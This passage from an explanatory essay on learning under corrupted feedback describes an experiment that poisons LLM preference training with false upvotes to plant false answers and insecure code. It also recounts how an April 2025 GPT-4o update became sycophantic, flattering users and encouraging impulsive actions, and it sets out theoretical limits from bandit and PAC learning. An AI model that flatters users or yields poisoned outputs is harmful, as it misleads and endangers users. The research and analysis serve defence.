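In the third row, fewer than 1% of the records are false. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of false votes matters more than their share. They suggest that ordinary feedback does little to cancel votes that all favour the same outcome, because most of it is about other things. Similarly, in the two-worlds attack, true rewards from the favoured arm do not correct the false rewards from the other arm.

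The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 records, of which up to 40% were false, the model went back to its original answers about made-up animals and financial news. With 5,000 false votes among 10,000 records, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. With DPO and 200 false votes, the rate was about 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the main results, but both rates are far below 51%. The insecure code is the more worrying case, probably because the model could already write it and training only had to make it do so more often.

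They also tried the coin-flip prompt on GPT-5, which gave the false answer 43% of the time. This shows that an attacker can get a much stronger model to produce false text to upvote. They couldn't test how training on those votes would change the model. Commercial systems may also filter votes before training, and limiting the number of records each account contributes would make 200 votes from one person much less useful to an attacker.

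False votes cannot poison training that uses no outsider's preferences. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes one such method, GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each question and a fixed rule scores them, for example by checking whether a mathematical result is correct. This protection holds when one trusted operator runs the training, but if untrusted computers generate some of the answers, an attacker can poison those instead. The rule can also be wrong, and many questions that people ask a chatbot cannot be scored by a fixed rule.

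### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Feedback can mislead training even when nobody tampers with it. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes GPT‑4o's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to a focus on short-term feedback. Neither account separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so they can't show that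 the ratings alone would have caused the sycophancy.

The ratings were real, so in bandit terms the attack cost was zero. But what users approved of in the moment differed from what OpenAI wanted the model to do. A robust bandit algorithm would not have helped, because its guarantee concerns how far rewards have been altered from their true values.

The safeguards also failed to stop the update. OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who liked it, but that test relied partly on the same kind of rating as the training. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would block future releases over concerns like the testers', even when the measurements look good.

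The bandit theorem doesn't cover systems with human review, because reviewers read the answers and so have information that isn't in the rewards. The learner's choices then no longer depend on the rewards alone. This information is useful only if reviewers can use it to stop a release.

### Two older impossibility results

Learning theory has lived with universal negative results for decades. An early one is by Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. It concerns learners that receive labelled examples and have to find a rule that classifies new ones. Each example is genuine with probability 1 − β. Otherwise, an adversary with unlimited computing power, who knows the true rule and the state of the learner, supplies anything it likes. Kearns and Li prove that a learner that must keep its error below ε under any distribution of examples can tolerate only

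β < ε/(1 + ε).

The limit holds for every learner, however much data and computing time it has, and for nearly every class of rules.

The proof again uses two cases that produce the same data. Suppose a spam filter has to choose between two rules and keep its error below 10%. The rules agree on most messages, but newsletters are spam only under rule 1 and invoices only under rule 2. If rule 1 is true, a tenth of genuine spam examples are newsletters, and the adversary replaces one spam example in eleven with an invoice. The filter then receives one newsletter and one invoice in every eleven spam examples. If rule 2 is true, a tenth of genuine spam examples are invoices, and the adversary inserts newsletters to produce the same mixture. The adversary can make the examples of legitimate mail match in the same way, so the filter has to guess, and a wrong guess gives an error of at least 10%.

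This adversary must corrupt a fixed share of the data, whereas a bandit attacker needs only a share that shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows. In World B, false rewards in 0.8% of rounds made the learner choose wrongly in the other 99.2%. Kearns and Li show that, for a finite class of rules and a large enough sample, picking the rule that best fits the examples keeps the error below ε whenever the share of false examples, β, is less than ε/4. With 0.8% false examples, the error is therefore at most slightly above 3.2%. This learner is harder to mislead because, unlike a bandit algorithm, it doesn't choose its examples.

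Researchers responded by no longer requiring a learner to work for every distribution. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024) notes that the limit applies when the distribution of examples is unrestricted. Its learner tolerates a constant share of malicious examples no matter how small the required error is, but this is possible only because the distribution is restricted.

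*Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) gives the learner a separate sample of clean, unlabelled examples. If an adversary replaces a share η of the labelled data, the learner's error is at most slightly above η, which is the best possible. In some cases an adversary can force an error of 2η on a learner that outputs one fixed rule, so this learner randomises between rules. With 5% of the labelled data corrupted, its error is about 5% instead of 10%. It uses a low-regret online algorithm to help find the right mixture of rules. Low regret is harmless here because the data have already been collected, so an attacker can no longer respond to the algorithm's choices.

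Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, prove a negative result about every bandit algorithm. Their adversary sets the true losses rather than falsifying them, and each loss may depend on everything the learner has done since the first round. Ordinary regret compares the learner with a fixed arm while holding the adversary's behaviour constant, which makes little sense if a different choice would have changed that behaviour. They therefore define policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost by pulling one arm from the start, given how the adversary would have reacted.

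In the proof, the adversary picks an arm that the learner is likely to pull first. If the learner pulls it, every arm has a loss of 1 in all later rounds. Otherwise, every arm has a loss of 0. With two arms, the learner pulls the chosen arm first with a probability of at least one half, so its expected policy regret over a million rounds is about 500,000 or more. Its ordinary regret is zero, because all arms have the same loss after the first round.

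No algorithm can undo the effect of a first action that changes losses forever, so Arora and colleagues limit the adversary's memory. If losses depend only on the current action and the previous m, the learner can pull the same arm for a block of rounds and treat the block's average loss as a single observation. Only the first m rounds of each block reflect the previous block's arm. Used this way, an algorithm with ordinary regret of order √T has policy regret of order T^(2/3). The blocks are about 100 rounds long when T is a million.

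Later work has kept this restriction and added others. In games where actions also change the state, *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) shows that low policy regret can be impossible to achieve even against an adversary with no memory, unless the adversary keeps responding in the same way. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) assumes that the adversary has bounded memory and responds in a fixed way.

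The remedies for different adversaries can conflict. BARBAR and similar algorithms rely on the adversary not knowing each choice until the reward is final. If a learner counters a different adversary by pulling the same arm for 100 rounds, the first pull reveals the other 99 choices in advance.

### Three readings of the negative results

Whether feedback is open matters less to a system's safety than who can change it and whether it measures the right thing. The experiments with upvotes suggest that open feedback is unsafe for systems that train on raw votes. But the bandit theorem is about someone who edits the feedback after seeing the choice, and that person is more likely to be an intruder or an employee than a member of the public. A site with a small group of trusted raters and a badly protected database can therefore be more exposed than one that lets anyone click. In the GPT-4o case,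 feedback misled the training even though no one had attacked it.

A more modest reading is that a defender can make attacks harder but cannot rule them out. This describes much of the theory well, since learners such as SE-WR withstand a larger attack budget by accepting higher regret when there is no attack. It also fits fraud for profit, but not an intruder who can edit a million records as easily as a thousand.

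The word "only" is too strong, however. With enough verified rewards, a bandit learner keeps its normal regret no matter how much the attacker corrupts the rest. In the second-page example, the structure of the problem alone means that the attacker needs a total amount of corruption proportional to T, and the learner gives up nothing.

The third reading, that trust must come from outside the algorithm, follows most directly from the proofs. If two worlds produce the same data, no calculation on those data can tell them apart. The learner therefore needs either information that the attacker can't alter, such as verified rewards or clean reference samples, or a limit on what the attacker can do. Defenses that use secret random draws or known budgets rely on such a limit.

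This reading could become true by definition. BARBAR needs neither trusted data nor a known budget, and one could either call it an exception or say that it relies on its random draws staying secret. The claim is useful only when it specifies what has to be trustworthy, so that someone can check it. For BARBAR, that is the order of events in the click pipeline. For the learner that shares one estimate across routes, it is the assumption that readers behave the same way on the second page whichever article they came from.

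An outside source also has to be independent of the feedback it is meant to check. OpenAI's trial with users was separate from training, but it relied on much the same people answering much the same question. The expert testers were more independent, but OpenAI overruled them.
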